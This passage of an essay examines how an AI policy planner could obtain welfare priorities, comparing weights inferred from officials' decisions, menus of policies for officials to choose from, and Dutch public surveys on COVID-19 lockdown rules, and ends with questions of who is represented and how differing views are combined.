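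Probably no one chose all of these weights. Officials first classed households as poor or not by income per person. They then used a statistical procedure to predict that class from characteristics such as housing and occupation, and community meetings changed the result for a few households. The analysis implies that a household whose head had finished middle school counted about half as much as one whose head had not. That may be a value judgement, or it may just reflect that education helps to predict income.

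Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have been mistaken about who would benefit, in which case the implied weights would differ from the ones they held. They suggest using the method as a "value audit" to show officials what their policy implies, so that they can change it if they disagree. This seems a much better use than feeding the weights straight into a planner, because an official who learns that a programme gives educated households half as much weight can say whether that was the intention.

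The Mexican government revised the score in 2003, though not because of such an audit. The new score implied a slightly higher weight on indigenous households than on others, and less extra weight on the poor than the old score had. In 2023 the researchers asked 429 Mexican residents which households should have priority. The 2003 score was closer than the old one to the median answer on all five characteristics they studied (indigenous status, income, household size, and the age and education of the household's head). The survey came 20 years after the revision, and its estimate for income is very imprecise, so this is only weak evidence that the revision brought the programme closer to what the public wanted.

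### Learning a welfare function from decisions

The inverse optimum method requires a theory of the best tax, and the PROGRESA method requires a ranking of households. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study a more general problem. They take many past choices between policies, along with the wellbeing of every affected person under each policy, and look for the generalized p-mean that best fits the choices.

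In the earlier example, policy X leaves two people with wellbeing of 10 and 2, and policy Y leaves both with 5. An official who chooses Y over X must have a p below about 0.35. If the same official later rejects Y in favour of a policy that leaves the two people with 10 and 3, their p must also be above about −0.5. These two decisions rule out both the utilitarian and the egalitarian function, and further decisions would narrow the range.

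Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if each person's weight is already known, the number of decisions the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the population. If the weights must be learned too, the number grows slightly faster than the population, which is a serious obstacle for a whole country. They add that running their algorithm at a national scale could take a prohibitive amount of computation.

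The method also works when officials make random mistakes. If they pick the wrong policy with a known probability ρ, the number of decisions that the proof requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Compared with no mistakes, this is about 1.6 times as many decisions when 10% are mistaken and 25 times as many when 40% are. A second version of the method makes the more realistic assumption that mistakes are more likely when two policies are nearly equal in welfare.

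But lobbying distorts decisions systematically, not randomly. If an industry pushes every decision in the same direction, observing more decisions makes the learner more confident in the wrong function. The same is true if officials consistently overestimate how well a measure works.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on data from a US nonprofit that distributes donated food. An earlier project had modelled how 18 donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations would rate hundreds of possible recipients. The researchers chose a value of p and a set of weights themselves, generated noisy decisions from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. With enough data and little noise, it came close. When it had to learn from choices between pairs of options, it estimated p less reliably at −1.62 than at 1.62. That is unfortunate, because a p below 0 gives strong priority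 to the worst-off, while hardly anyone would want a public policy with a p above 1, which favours the better-off.

Since the decisions were simulated, the test shows that the algorithm can find a p-mean when one exists, but not that real officials behave as if they had one. The motivating example is the thousands of decisions that US health officials made during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as closing schools, which helped medically vulnerable people but probably hurt students and parents. To apply the method there, someone would first have to estimate how each decision affected everyone's wellbeing. Errors in those estimates would distort the inferred priorities, just as a wrong value of e distorts the weights in the tax case.

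Pardeshi and colleagues also suggest that a planner could imitate a successful decision maker in new situations. But judging a decision maker successful already requires a standard of success, which the method was supposed to supply.

### Offering officials a choice of policies

The second approach is to show officials what different policies would do and ask them to pick one. They never have to name a value of α or p, and voters can see which options the officials turned down. This fits the argument from mandate better than inferring what officials wanted, because the officials now in office make the choice.

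In the earlier epidemic example, the loose policy A scored 0.2 on health and 0.9 on the economy, the moderate policy B scored 0.6 and 0.7, and the strict policy C scored 0.9 and 0.3. All three are on the Pareto frontier, because switching from any one to another means losing on health or on the economy. A fourth policy, D, that scored 0.5 and 0.6 would be worse than B on both measures, so officials could discard it whatever their priorities.

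The frontier can include sensible compromises that would never have the highest weighted sum. Suppose a fifth policy scores 0.4 on health and 0.78 on the economy. It is on the frontier because A is worse for health and B is worse for the economy. But A has a higher weighted score than the fifth policy whenever α is below 0.375, and B does whenever α is above about 0.29, so the fifth policy never ranks first. An official looking at the whole frontier might still prefer it.

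Björkegren and colleagues drew a frontier of this kind for PROGRESA, and the programme's actual allocation was close to it. If officials had cared only about schooling, they could have cut missed school days from 0.169 to 0.146 per child per month, but the programme would then have prioritised smaller and richer households.

Frontiers become hard to use when there are many objectives. If each of 12 neighbourhoods has its own, a policy stays on the frontier as long as every alternative is worse for at least one neighbourhood, and that may be true of thousands of policies. Kim and colleagues note that a full frontier usually takes a lot of computation and gives officials little guidance on how to choose from it. They instead propose a short menu of policies, which they call a portfolio. For every p from minus infinity to 1, the portfolio must contain at least one policy whose welfare is close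 to the best attainable.

Policies X and Y illustrate this guarantee. Y is the best policy for any p below about 0.35. At p = 1, Y scores 5 and X scores 6, so a menu with only Y reaches at worst 5/6 (about 0.83) of the best attainable welfare. A menu with only X reaches 0.4 at worst, because X scores 2 and Y scores 5 under the egalitarian function. A menu with both policies reaches 1.

For larger problems, the algorithm works through the values of p in order:

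1. The user sets a target, such as 90% of the best attainable welfare.
2. The algorithm starts at a very low p and finds the best policy for it. With 12 groups and a target of 90%, it starts at about −24. The best policy there also meets the target for every lower p, including the egalitarian extreme.
3. It then looks for a higher p up to which this policy still meets the target, narrowing the search by repeatedly halving an interval.
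4. It moves to that p, finds the best policy there, and repeats the search until it reaches p = 1.

The search can skip most values of p because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy's score at p = −24 is at least 90% of the best score any policy reaches at p = −3. Between those values, the policy scores at least as high as it does at −24, and no policy scores higher than the best score at −3. The policy therefore reaches at least 90% of the best attainable score throughout the interval.

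### How well a short menu covers the options

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit. The programme sends mothers weekly automated voice messages about their own and their children's health. Health workers can also phone a limited number of women each week to keep them engaged, and the policy decides whom they call. The researchers simulated 12 weeks of the programme using data on 2,100 women. In a second test, a fictional aid agency distributed supplies among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a natural disaster.

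The table gives the worst result over all values of p, as a share of the best attainable welfare.

| Policies on the menu | Health calls in India | Simulated disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.706 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

In the health programme, a single policy was nearly good enough for any p, so a long argument about p would have been mostly wasted. The choice of p mattered much more in the disaster, where four policies were needed to cover the range almost completely. Four policies picked at random from the same set reached only 0.609. A government could run such a test before deciding how long to spend choosing a function.

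The guarantee depends on finding the best policy at each p. In a third test, with a simulated taxi that had to serve four routes, a menu of three policies reached 0.97, but a menu of eight reached only 0.87, below its target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding the best policy exactly. The search can also take a lot of computation. Finding a menu of seven policies for the health programme required solving the optimisation problem 69 times. A version of the algorithm that uses less computation solved it seven times and reached 0.990.

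Policies with nearly equal welfare scores can benefit very different people, so the remaining choice can matter even at a score of 0.982. At a p of about 0.35, X and Y score the same, but the second person has 2 under X and 5 under Y. In the health programme, Kim and colleagues show a menu of three policies that affect women differently depending on their age and education. Health workers choosing between them would be deciding which women to help, and the welfare score would be of little use in that decision.

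The menu can also leave out a choice that people care about. Because p-means are symmetric, a policy that leaves Ann with 10 and Bob with 2 scores the same as one that leaves Ann with 2 and Bob with 10. Once the first policy is on the menu, the second adds nothing to the guarantee, so the algorithm may leave it out. Bob would prefer the second policy, and so might an official who thinks that Bob's group has waited long enough. If the menu is meant to inform a political choice, its designers should look for policies that differ in who gains, as well as policies that cover the range of p.

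### Who draws up the menu

Officials can choose only from the options they see, so whoever selects those options can determine the policy. A minister who gives equal weight to health and the economy would choose B from the full set of A, B and C. If the staff leave out B, the minister goes on record as choosing C, a strict lockdown that the minister would have rejected with full information.

In the tests by Kim and colleagues, much of the selection happened before the algorithm ran. For the health programme, the menu came from 200 policies, each trained on a reward function that a language model had proposed to match a stated preference. For the disaster, the researchers generated 10,000 policies from six priorities they had chosen themselves, such as helping the poorest or the most remote areas first, along with mixtures of these and some random priorities. The scores in the table compare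 each menu with the best policy in its own set, so the score of 0.924 would be just as high even if the language model had missed a much better way to choose whom to call.

Officials could reduce this problem by asking for options they weren't shown, and the staff could publish the full set of options they started from. But officials who can ask for more options can also ask for more simulations, and may keep adjusting the model until its results support what they already wanted to do.

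Even with a complete menu, accountability works only through people who can vote. A governor who keeps bars open answers to the state's voters, not to people across the border who catch the virus as a result. Children who miss a year of school can't vote against the minister who closed it. An official who wants to be re-elected has less reason to give these groups the weight an impartial welfare function would.

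## The view that the affected public should set the priorities

On the third view, a planner should get its priorities directly from the people who will live with the policy, because elections can fail to supply them. Voters can punish a minister for a lockdown only after it has happened. The lockdowns of 2020 had played no part in earlier election campaigns, so even a popular government couldn't claim that voters had told it how many lost incomes a saved life was worth.

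*Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) gives three arguments for this view. The first is that public participation gives the government better information. People on low incomes may ignore a quarantine order because they can't afford to stay at home, which experts can easily overlook. Drive-through testing in South Korea began as a citizen's idea. The second argument is that people have a right to a say in decisions that deeply affect their lives, especially when those decisions create winners and losers that no election mandate covered. The third is that people who have taken part may accept the result more readily and follow the rules, which would make the rules work better.

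One of these arguments can hold when another fails. A good survey that hardly anyone hears about could supply the information, but it wouldn't increase acceptance. And if people have a right to a say, they have it even when officials learn nothing new from their answers.

### How 30,000 people chose between lockdown rules

In spring 2020, Dutch researchers tried this on a large scale with a participatory value evaluation (PVE). In a PVE, citizens choose a bundle of policies under a stated limit, and their choices show how they weigh the policies' effects. From 29 April to 4 May, participants advised the government on which lockdown rules to relax between 20 May and 20 July.

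A website offered eight options. For each one, participants saw how much it would add to the pressure on the healthcare system, along with estimates of five other effects:

- extra deaths among people under 70
- extra deaths among people over 70
- extra lasting physical injuries, for example from postponed operations
- lasting mental injuries prevented
- households spared a long-term loss of at least 15% of their income

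Participants could choose any bundle, or none, as long as the total added pressure stayed within 50%. The site displayed warnings that the system would be overstretched above 25% and seriously overstretched above 40%. The participants were 3,358 members of a survey panel, selected to match the adult population in age and gender, and 26,293 volunteers. On average, the volunteers wanted to relax the rules somewhat further than the panel members did.

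Some participants read that reopening contact professions, such as hairdressing, would cause 200 extra deaths among people over 70, and others read that it would cause 1,000. The researchers varied the figure because they couldn't have worked out how much the deaths mattered to the choice if everyone had seen the same one. They prepared 60 versions of the effects in all.

After giving their advice, participants also marked options that the government should not consider. Mouter, Spruit and colleagues (2020), in *Leaving the smart lock down together*, give the results for the panel:

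| Option | Chose it | Wanted it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen contact professions | 50% | 18% |
| Allow contact with close family from other households | 46% | 19% |
| Reopen other businesses, except hospitality | 42% | 15% |
| Let young people meet in small groups | 34% | 28% |
| Allow visitors in nursing and care homes | 29% | 29% |
| Reopen hospitality and entertainment | 20% | 42% |
| Lift all restrictions for people with immunity | 17% | 41% |
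| Lift all restrictions in the northern provinces | 8% | 49% |

On average, panel members chose bundles that added 28% to the pressure, well below the 50% they were allowed. Most participants evidently saw some value in leaving part of the hospital capacity free, unlike a planner that treats capacity only as a cap.

### From choices to weights

To turn the choices into weights, the researchers assumed that each participant picked the bundle with the highest total value, including the value of any healthcare capacity left unused. The value of a single option is

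exp(δ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₅x₅ + ε).

The x's are the five listed effects, and each β is the weight on one of them, the same for every option. Each option also has its own constant δ, which covers whatever else makes it attractive or unattractive, and ε is random variation between people. The researchers looked for the values of δ and β that made the observed choices most likely.

The researchers told participants what effects to expect, whereas economists who infer a government's priorities from its tax rates have to guess what effects the government expected. Telling participants the effects helps only if they believed the researchers.

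The estimated weights per 10,000 cases were −0.8486 for deaths of people under 70, −0.5084 for deaths of people over 70, −0.1082 for physical injuries and +0.0076 for households spared a loss of income. Mouter and colleagues conclude that preventing 100 deaths under 70 was as attractive as preventing 168 deaths over 70 (the printed coefficients give 167). One extra death under 70 cancelled out the benefit of sparing about 112 households a loss of income (0.8486 / 0.0076).

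These estimates are imprecise. If the errors in the two death weights are independent, the 95% range for the 168 runs from roughly 90 to 250, so the data don't quite rule out equal weights for younger and older people. When the researchers added participants' gender, age and education to the model, the figure fell to 148. The 112 households could plausibly be from about 40 to 190. Hernández, Mouter and Itten (2021) released the response data in *Participatory Value Evaluation for relaxation of COVID-19 measures*, so anyone can re-estimate the weights.

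Preventing mental injuries had no detectable weight. The estimate was 0.0006, with a standard error more than five times as large.

### What a planner with only the weights would miss

A planner that received only these five weights would give almost no value to mental health, yet many participants raised it in their written reasons. Of the 600 participants whose arguments the researchers counted, 123 supported family contact because it would improve people's wellbeing, and 77 wrote that the risk of infection in nursing homes didn't outweigh the risk of loneliness or dying alone. Perhaps participants judged the mental benefit of an option from its name and took little notice of the number next to it, since most people already have an idea of what a visit means to someone in a nursing home. That benefit would then appear in δ and not in the weight on mental injuries.

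The constants were generally large. Contact professions had the highest δ, at 3.19, while lifting all restrictions in the north had 1.66. With identical listed effects, the first option would be valued about 4.6 times as highly as the second. Raising the number of deaths over 70 from 200 to 1,000 lowers an option's value by only 4%. According to the model, it would take about 30,000 extra deaths over 70 to cancel the difference between the two options. Participants never saw numbers close to that. The figure mainly shows how little the stated deaths affected their choices, and it would be a mistake to read it as a trade that the Dutch public would accept.

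Suppose reopening contact professions and lifting all restrictions in the north had the same effects, except that the northern plan spared another 1,000 households a loss of income. A planner who used only the five weights would choose the northern plan. But only 8% of the panel chose to lift all restrictions in the north, and almost half wanted the government to rule that option out.

Mouter and colleagues attribute this mainly to a wish for "unity" over "division". One participant wrote that "it is not wise to create divisions" when the country has to get through a crisis together. Participants made similar objections to exempting people with immunity. In the responses the researchers read, several participants described different rules for different regions or age groups as discrimination, but none called it unfair to treat hairdressers differently from restaurants.

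Practical doubts were at least as common, though. Among the 600 participants, 113 wrote that the northern plan would undermine solidarity, and 122 wrote that it would be almost impossible to enforce because people would travel north for entertainment. For the immunity plan, 70 feared it would divide society and 121 distrusted the tests.

How a planner should handle unity depends on why people want it. If they value equal rules for their own sake, a social welfare function based only on individual wellbeing can't represent this. It must give two policies the same score if each person is equally well off under both, even if one divides the country. But many participants also feared that special exemptions would erode support for the remaining rules. A good simulation could represent this as lower compliance, and adding a separate term for unity would then count some of that harm twice.

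### Choosing between effects alone

*Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, 2020) reports a discrete choice experiment run a week before the PVE. About 1,000 Dutch adults each chose nine times between two strategies for leaving lockdown, without seeing the names of the policies involved. The strategies differed in deaths, physical injuries, mental injuries, children falling behind at school, households losing income, a one-off tax and work pressure in healthcare.

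The table compares the two studies. Each number is how many cases of the harm count as much as one death.

| Harm | PVE, death under 70 | PVE, death over 70 | Discrete choice experiment, death at any age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting physical injury | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Lasting mental injury | No detectable weight | No detectable weight | 15 |
| Household with a long-term loss of income | 112 | 67 | 77 |
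| Child with a lasting disadvantage at school | Not included | Not included | 18 |

The results are fairly close for income but not for mental injury. Even at the upper end of the PVE's margin of error, it would take about 70 mental injuries to equal the death of one person over 70. This fits the idea that PVE participants got much of their information from the names, since participants in the other experiment had only the numbers.

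Asking people about unnamed strategies produces weights that a planner can apply to any policy, including ones nobody has proposed yet, but it can't reveal that people object to exempting one region. Naming the options reveals such objections but makes the weights harder to interpret.

Chorus and colleagues also checked their results against official values. Participants disliked 10,000 deaths about as much as a one-off tax of €2,900 per household. Across eight million households, that is about €2.3 million per death avoided, compared with the €2.6 million the Dutch road authority uses for road safety.

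Participants' priorities varied widely around the average. When the researchers sorted participants statistically into three groups, about a fifth were in a group that strongly disliked taxes but gave deaths no detectable weight. Older people were more common in this group than in the whole sample, even though they were at higher risk of dying from the virus.

Some people may also refuse to trade lives for money at all, which a weighted sum can't represent. Chorus and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for any strategy that combined more deaths with lower taxes than its alternative. In their main model, about three-quarters of participants belonged to groups with an aversion to this combination, while the other quarter seemed to like it. In simpler versions of the model, only about 10% of participants showed an aversion. The researchers hadn't designed the experiment to separate this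 aversion from an ordinary dislike of deaths and taxes, and they say the question needs more research.

### Who wrote the questions

Officials and academics chose what the public could give an opinion on. The design of the PVE began on 9 April 2020 with an online brainstorm, where staff from the ministries of health and finance and the national public health institute (RIVM) discussed the options and effects they were already considering. The researchers then took a shortlist to academics, who changed it. The northern option was included because some academics had argued for it publicly. Academics also suggested splitting deaths into two groups at age 70, to find out whether the public would weigh the groups differently.

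The public didn't decide in either experiment whether age should be a factor. The PVE distinguished deaths by age. An early draft of the discrete choice experiment did too, with three age groups, but the researchers dropped the distinction because policymakers and RIVM analysts said that age wasn't relevant to the trade-offs they faced. A planner trained on the PVE would therefore value preventing a death under 70 about 1.7 times as highly as preventing one over 70, while a planner trained on the discrete choice experiment would value them equally.

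Education is a similar case. Participants in the discrete choice experiment gave it considerable weight, but the PVE had no option for schools and listed no effects on children's learning, so its participants couldn't give education any weight.

Participants could go beyond the list only by writing comments. Some wanted osteopaths to reopen before tattooists, or museums before bars, and one suggested closing bars at 8 p.m. Others raised points that the researchers hadn't seen in the media or heard from officials, such as that restaurants, unlike hairdressers, could find other ways to earn money. Many also admitted that they were already breaking the rule on family visits, which is useful information for modelling compliance. These comments are good evidence for the first argument, that participation brings in new information. But participants wrote more than 100,000 comments, and the researchers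 had time to analyse those of only 2,237 people.

### The 2022 exercise

In February 2022, RIVM commissioned a second exercise, on how the Netherlands should respond if the virus returned. *Stepping into the shoes of the policy maker* (Mouter, Jara and colleagues, 2022) described four scenarios, ranging from a quiet spring to a dangerous new variant. Each of the 2,011 participants advised on three of them. This time they chose which measures to impose, and a meter on the screen showed the remaining risk of overloaded hospitals.

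The researchers could again calculate exchange rates from the answers. In the quiet spring scenario, the average participant thought advising people to keep 1.5 metres apart was worthwhile only if it cut the risk to hospitals by about 11 percentage points. The best bundle for that scenario was handwashing, not shaking hands, ventilation, and staying at home with symptoms. For an autumn wave, it was a booster campaign, working from home, and self-testing.

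A separate group of 2,958 people rated how acceptable they found the same measures. The two groups ranked the measures similarly, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90 (1 would be an identical order), but their levels of support differed. In the quiet spring, 32% of the first group chose compulsory masks, while 50% of the second found them acceptable. With the dangerous variant, more of the first group chose an evening lockdown (56%) than the second found one acceptable (30%), and the same was true of closing schools (41% and 22%).

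The rules of the exercise probably explain much of this reversal. In the worst scenario, the first group had to bring the risk down from 100% to below 70%, so unlike the second group, they couldn't reject every painful measure. Mouter and colleagues conclude that most people didn't support lockdown measures even with the dangerous variant. That holds in both groups for closing schools, restaurants and sports venues, but only in the second group for an evening lockdown. A planner could use either set of answers to learn which measures people prefer, but its estimate of how much restriction people will tolerate would depend on which set it used.

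The second group also divided points between possible goals of the policy. According to RIVM's *Public opinion keep society open and continue providing healthcare during COVID-19 surge*, people's first priority was to avoid delays to operations, followed by social, mental and economic health. Some participants received extra information about which measures would suit each goal. TU Delft's *Long-term strategy Corona policy* reports that this made no substantial difference to their advice.

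### What the Dutch government did with the results

Mouter and colleagues sent draft results to the health ministry and RIVM on 4 May 2020, and the final results on 6 May. That same day, the government decided to begin by reopening contact professions, which was the public's favourite option. It also kept the same rules for every region. The researchers say they don't know whether their results affected either decision.

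There are reasons to doubt that the results influenced policy. The government's expert advisers, the OMT (2020), received a request for advice on 1 May and dated their reply 4 May, the day the draft results arrived. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, had already urged the government not to wait until 20 May to reopen contact professions if the experts approved. The researchers had no contact with parliament and didn't know whether it had received their report.

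The government did acknowledge the results in a 2022 letter to parliament on the long-term strategy. In *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, Kuipers and van Gennip (2022) wrote that the preference studies had given valuable insights into behaviour, which they planned to use in talks with each sector about its own package of measures.

The same letter gives the strategy two equal goals: to keep social and economic life going and to keep healthcare accessible to everyone. The ministers had announced these goals on 8 February, ten days before the second group of participants began to rank goals of their own, so their ranking can't have determined the ministers' goals. Calling the two goals equal also doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Wetenschapstoets conform artikel 3.1 Comptabiliteitswet 2016* (2022), an academic review of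 the strategy, found that its broad aim did justice to public feeling but its weighing of values was unclear. It also asked how far the government had considered the views of different groups.

### Whether people have settled views

Critics of such surveys argue that most people have no settled view on how many lost incomes a life is worth. People form opinions by talking to others and asking questions, and someone who has to answer alone may make up an answer. A planner trained on those answers would be optimising for preferences that respondents did not hold before the survey.

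About 80% of participants in 2020 said the PVE was a good way to involve citizens in the decision, and 6% said it wasn't. This shows that people were willing to face such trade-offs, but it isn't evidence that they had settled views, because people can appreciate being consulted and still be unsure of their answers. More than 70% said they were convinced of their advice, though about a third had changed their opinion while taking part.

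In 2022, two separate groups ranked the measures in much the same order, and extra information didn't change people's priorities much. The value of a life in the discrete choice experiment was close to the official one. But the stated number of deaths had little effect on choices in the PVE, the weight on mental injury depended on the method, and support for an evening lockdown was nearly twice as high in one format as in the other. People seem to have fairly stable views on which measures are better or worse, but much less stable views on the exchange rates between outcomes, which are what a planner needs most.

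In 2020, 69% of participants thought that the government should give more weight to experts' advice than to citizens' advice, and only 5% thought the reverse. In 2022, 23% thought citizens' advice should get more weight, which TU Delft presents as a sign that citizens increasingly want their preferences to count. The real increase was probably smaller, because most of the 2020 respondents were volunteers, while the 2022 participants came from a survey panel. Among the 2020 panel members who answered the question, the share was already 10%.

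The evidence that participation makes people accept decisions is weaker. In 2020, 40% of participants said they would find the government's final decision easier to accept because it had involved them, and just over 20% disagreed. Only 18% expected to follow the rules more closely. In 2022, more than 60% said the decision would be more acceptable to them. All these figures are people's predictions about themselves, and neither study compared participants' later behaviour with non-participants'.

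### Deliberation in small groups

If people need discussion to form a view, a government could convene a mini-public. Usually 15 to 100 randomly selected citizens hear from and question experts, then discuss the options with an independent facilitator before giving joint advice. Mouter and colleagues accept that this probably produces better-considered preferences than a participatory value evaluation (PVE), though they had no direct comparison.

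Deliberation seems especially suitable for deciding who should get scarce ventilators or intensive-care beds. The ratio of 100 to 168 describes how people reacted to deaths that a relaxed rule might cause across the country, not how they think a doctor should choose between two patients. People setting rules for that choice would probably want to ask doctors about the chances of survival and hear from older and disabled people, neither of which was possible on the PVE website.

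Time is the main obstacle to consulting the public in a pandemic. In 2007, a US project brought together 260 citizens and 50 officials and other stakeholders to discuss control measures for pandemic influenza. The meetings took a month, but the whole project took eight, from planning to final report. The 2020 PVE took less than a month from the first brainstorm to the final results. A government could run deliberations before a pandemic, as the US project did, but it would have to ask about a disease whose severity nobody yet knew. The US project may have built trust among its participants, but its evaluators concluded that such deliberations might need to be used more widely to assure citizens and officials that the plans were sound.

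Mouter and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. A mini-public would choose the options for a PVE, thousands of people would complete it, and the mini-public would then turn the results into recommendations. This would give citizens some control over the agenda, which they didn't have in 2020. With it, they could have added an option for schools, for example, or decided whether to separate deaths by age. Discussion has its own risks, such as groupthink, and Mouter and colleagues doubt whether a group of 100 can reflect the preferences of a whole country.

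## Who counts as representative and how disagreement is combined

A government that wants to use the public's priorities has to decide whose answers to collect and what to do when they conflict. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), which is about AI that acts on the ethical views of society as a whole, divides this task into three choices: standing (who gets a say), measurement (how to find out what each person thinks) and aggregation (how to combine their views). Baum argues that society has no single ethical view, because the result depends on how these choices are made.

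Designers can't leave these choices to the public or to the AI, because even a vote on who may vote needs an initial list of voters. For example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### Children, future people and non-citizens

A person can have standing with an AI planner because the welfare function includes their wellbeing or because they help choose the function. The two don't always go together. The health index in the pandemic simulation counts children's deaths, but the Dutch survey panel that gave its priorities in 2020 included only adults.

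About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Elections exclude children on the grounds that they can't yet make reasoned judgements about whom to vote for. Baum thinks excluding them may do little harm as long as their parents have a say, since parents care a great deal about their children. That argument is weaker in a pandemic, when a parent at high medical risk might want schools closed for longer than is good for the child.

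Future people are in a weaker position because most people care less about the future than about the present. How much less depends on how researchers measure it. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the yearly discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future gains and losses, ran from −6% to infinity. At 5%, a death avoided in 50 years counts about 9% as much as one avoided today, and at an infinite rate it doesn't count at all. This matters for the pandemic planner, which borrowed $4.4 trillion when the federal government put more weight on health, because some of the people who would repay that debt weren't born in 2020.

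Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, so a proxy would have to answer for them, and the designer would have to decide how many votes the proxy gets. One vote for every future person would let the proxy outvote everyone alive. If the proxy instead got a fixed share of the votes, such as a tenth, future people would have whatever influence the designer thought reasonable.

Legal standing usually belongs to citizens, as Baum notes, and the Dutch researchers wanted their panel to show the preferences of "the average Dutch citizen". But foreign residents also catch the virus and lose jobs. A planner could include their deaths and incomes in the welfare function without asking their opinions, though they would then depend on citizens to give them a fair weight. People abroad are even easier to overlook, especially in a simulation where infections never cross a border.

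If experts write the social welfare function, they must still decide whether future people and foreigners count. Baum thinks these decisions can matter more than whether designers consult the public.

### Volunteers, random selection and quotas

The Dutch exercise gave the same choices to a survey panel and to anyone else who wanted to take part, and it shows how much the results can depend on who responds. On average, the panel accepted 28% more pressure on healthcare, and the volunteers accepted 32% more. A much larger share of the panel advised against relaxing any rules. The two groups disagreed most clearly about reopening hospitality and entertainment, which 20% of the panel recommended and 45% opposed (the researchers' earlier report put opposition at 42%), while supporters outnumbered opponents among the volunteers.

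A larger sample reduces errors due to chance but not errors due to who chooses to take part, so the volunteers' answers aren't necessarily a better guide to public opinion, even though volunteers outnumbered panel members almost eight to one. Mouter and colleagues warn that supporters or opponents of a measure could mobilise like-minded people to fill in an open survey. They nevertheless pooled volunteers and panel members for their main estimates, so volunteers supplied 89% of the data behind the finding that 100 deaths under 70 count as much as 168 deaths over 70. They also published estimates for each group.

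Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an extreme case of self-selection because it learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter. A small group of persistent users taught it obscenities that many other people didn't want. Baum compares this to a rule of "vote early and often". In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers how people might deliberately bias such systems, in the worst case by changing who belongs to the society.

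The usual protection is random selection with quotas. Organisers draw names at random, then reserve places by characteristics such as age, gender and region so that the group matches the population. The random draw makes it hard for campaigners to get selected. The quotas correct imbalances that arise by chance or because some kinds of people decline more often.

Quotas make a panel representative only on the characteristics they cover. The Dutch researchers drew their panel at random to match age and gender, but highly educated people were still over-represented, and highly educated men with high incomes were relatively keen to reopen.

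Suppose half of a population has a degree and wants a health weight α of 0.3, while the other half wants 0.6. The population average is 0.45, but a sample in which 80% have a degree gives 0.36, even if it matches the population in age and gender. Researchers could correct this by counting each person without a degree 2.5 times and each graduate 0.625 times. But the correction assumes that the people without degrees who answered think like those who didn't answer. If people who distrust the government rarely answer surveys, census data won't show how many of them are missing from the sample.

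Small groups can also leave out minorities by chance. In a random group of 100 citizens, a minority that makes up 2% of the population gets two seats on average but has a 13% chance of getting none. A quota can guarantee the two seats, but quotas can't do this for every minority at once. Two genders, five age bands, four levels of education and ten regions already make 400 combinations, four times the number of seats.

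Matching the population may also be the wrong aim when a policy affects some people far more than others. Of the Dutch participants who recommended allowing visitors in nursing homes, 71% expected no effect on their own lives. A representative sample would contain few nursing-home residents, although they had the most to gain from visits and the most to lose from an outbreak. Organisers could give residents extra seats, but they would then have to decide how much more a resident's opinion should count.

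Even with the right people in the sample, a planner has to decide what counts as their view. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from this person's behaviour would speed, and one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. The Dutch exercise had a similar conflict, because many participants who advised the government on the rule about family visits admitted they were already breaking it.

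### Averaging three health weights

Suppose three equally large groups want different health weights. Restaurant owners want 0.2, office workers 0.3, and people with serious lung disease 0.9. The table's last column uses the earlier example in which a planner switches from a loose policy to a strict one at an α of about 0.57.

| How the planner combines the answers | Resulting α | Policy |
|---|---|---|
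| Mean | 0.47 | Loose |
| Median | 0.30 | Loose |
| Mean of the ratios α/(1 − α) | 0.76 | Strict |
| Mean of the ratios (1 − α)/α | 0.32 | Loose |
| Mean, if people with lung disease supply half the respondents | 0.58 | Strict |
| Mean, if restaurant owners report 0 | 0.40 | Loose |
| Median, if restaurant owners report 0 | 0.30 | Loose |

The three groups' ratios α/(1 − α) are 0.25, 0.43 and 9. Their mean is 3.23, which corresponds to an α of 3.23/4.23, or 0.76. Averaging the ratios is equivalent to averaging the dollar values that people put on a life. In the earlier example of full closure (20,000 lives saved for $100 billion), the three groups value a life at $1.25 million, $2.1 million and $45 million, and the average is about $16 million. An official who averaged the dollar values would therefore impose the strict policy, while one who averaged the α's from the same opinions would choose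 the loose one.

Averaging ratios can also give one person complete control. Someone who refuses to trade any lives for money might report an α of 1. Their ratio is infinite, so the average is infinite too, and the planner ignores the economy whatever everyone else wants. Baum describes the same difficulty with "protected" values, which people think nobody should trade against anything else. A designer can cap the strength of any view, but that misrepresents people who hold such values.

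The mean of the α's is less extreme, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Restaurant owners can lower the mean from 0.47 to 0.40, which is closer to what they want, by reporting 0 instead of 0.2. People with lung disease have the same incentive to report 1. Neither exaggeration changes the median.

The median is still sensitive to who is in the sample, so careful sampling is still necessary. If half the respondents have lung disease, half the answers are 0.9 and the other half are 0.3 or lower. Any number between 0.3 and 0.9 is then a median, and adding one respondent would move it to 0.9 if that person has lung disease or to 0.3 if not.

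Grouping the answers by district can change the result again. Suppose five voters want an α of 0.2 and four want 0.6, so the median is 0.2. Now divide them into three districts. Two districts each have two voters who want 0.6 and one who wants 0.2, and the last has three who want 0.2. The district medians are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, whose median is 0.6. Baum points out that dividing voters into groups can also protect minorities, as when the US Senate gives small states as many seats as large ones.

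### When the median works

If the planner always adopts the median of people's favourite values of α, nobody can gain by exaggerating or otherwise lying about their favourite, as long as everyone's preferences are single-peaked. This means that each person has one favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. Under the same condition, if the number of voters is odd, the median favourite also beats every other value in a majority vote.

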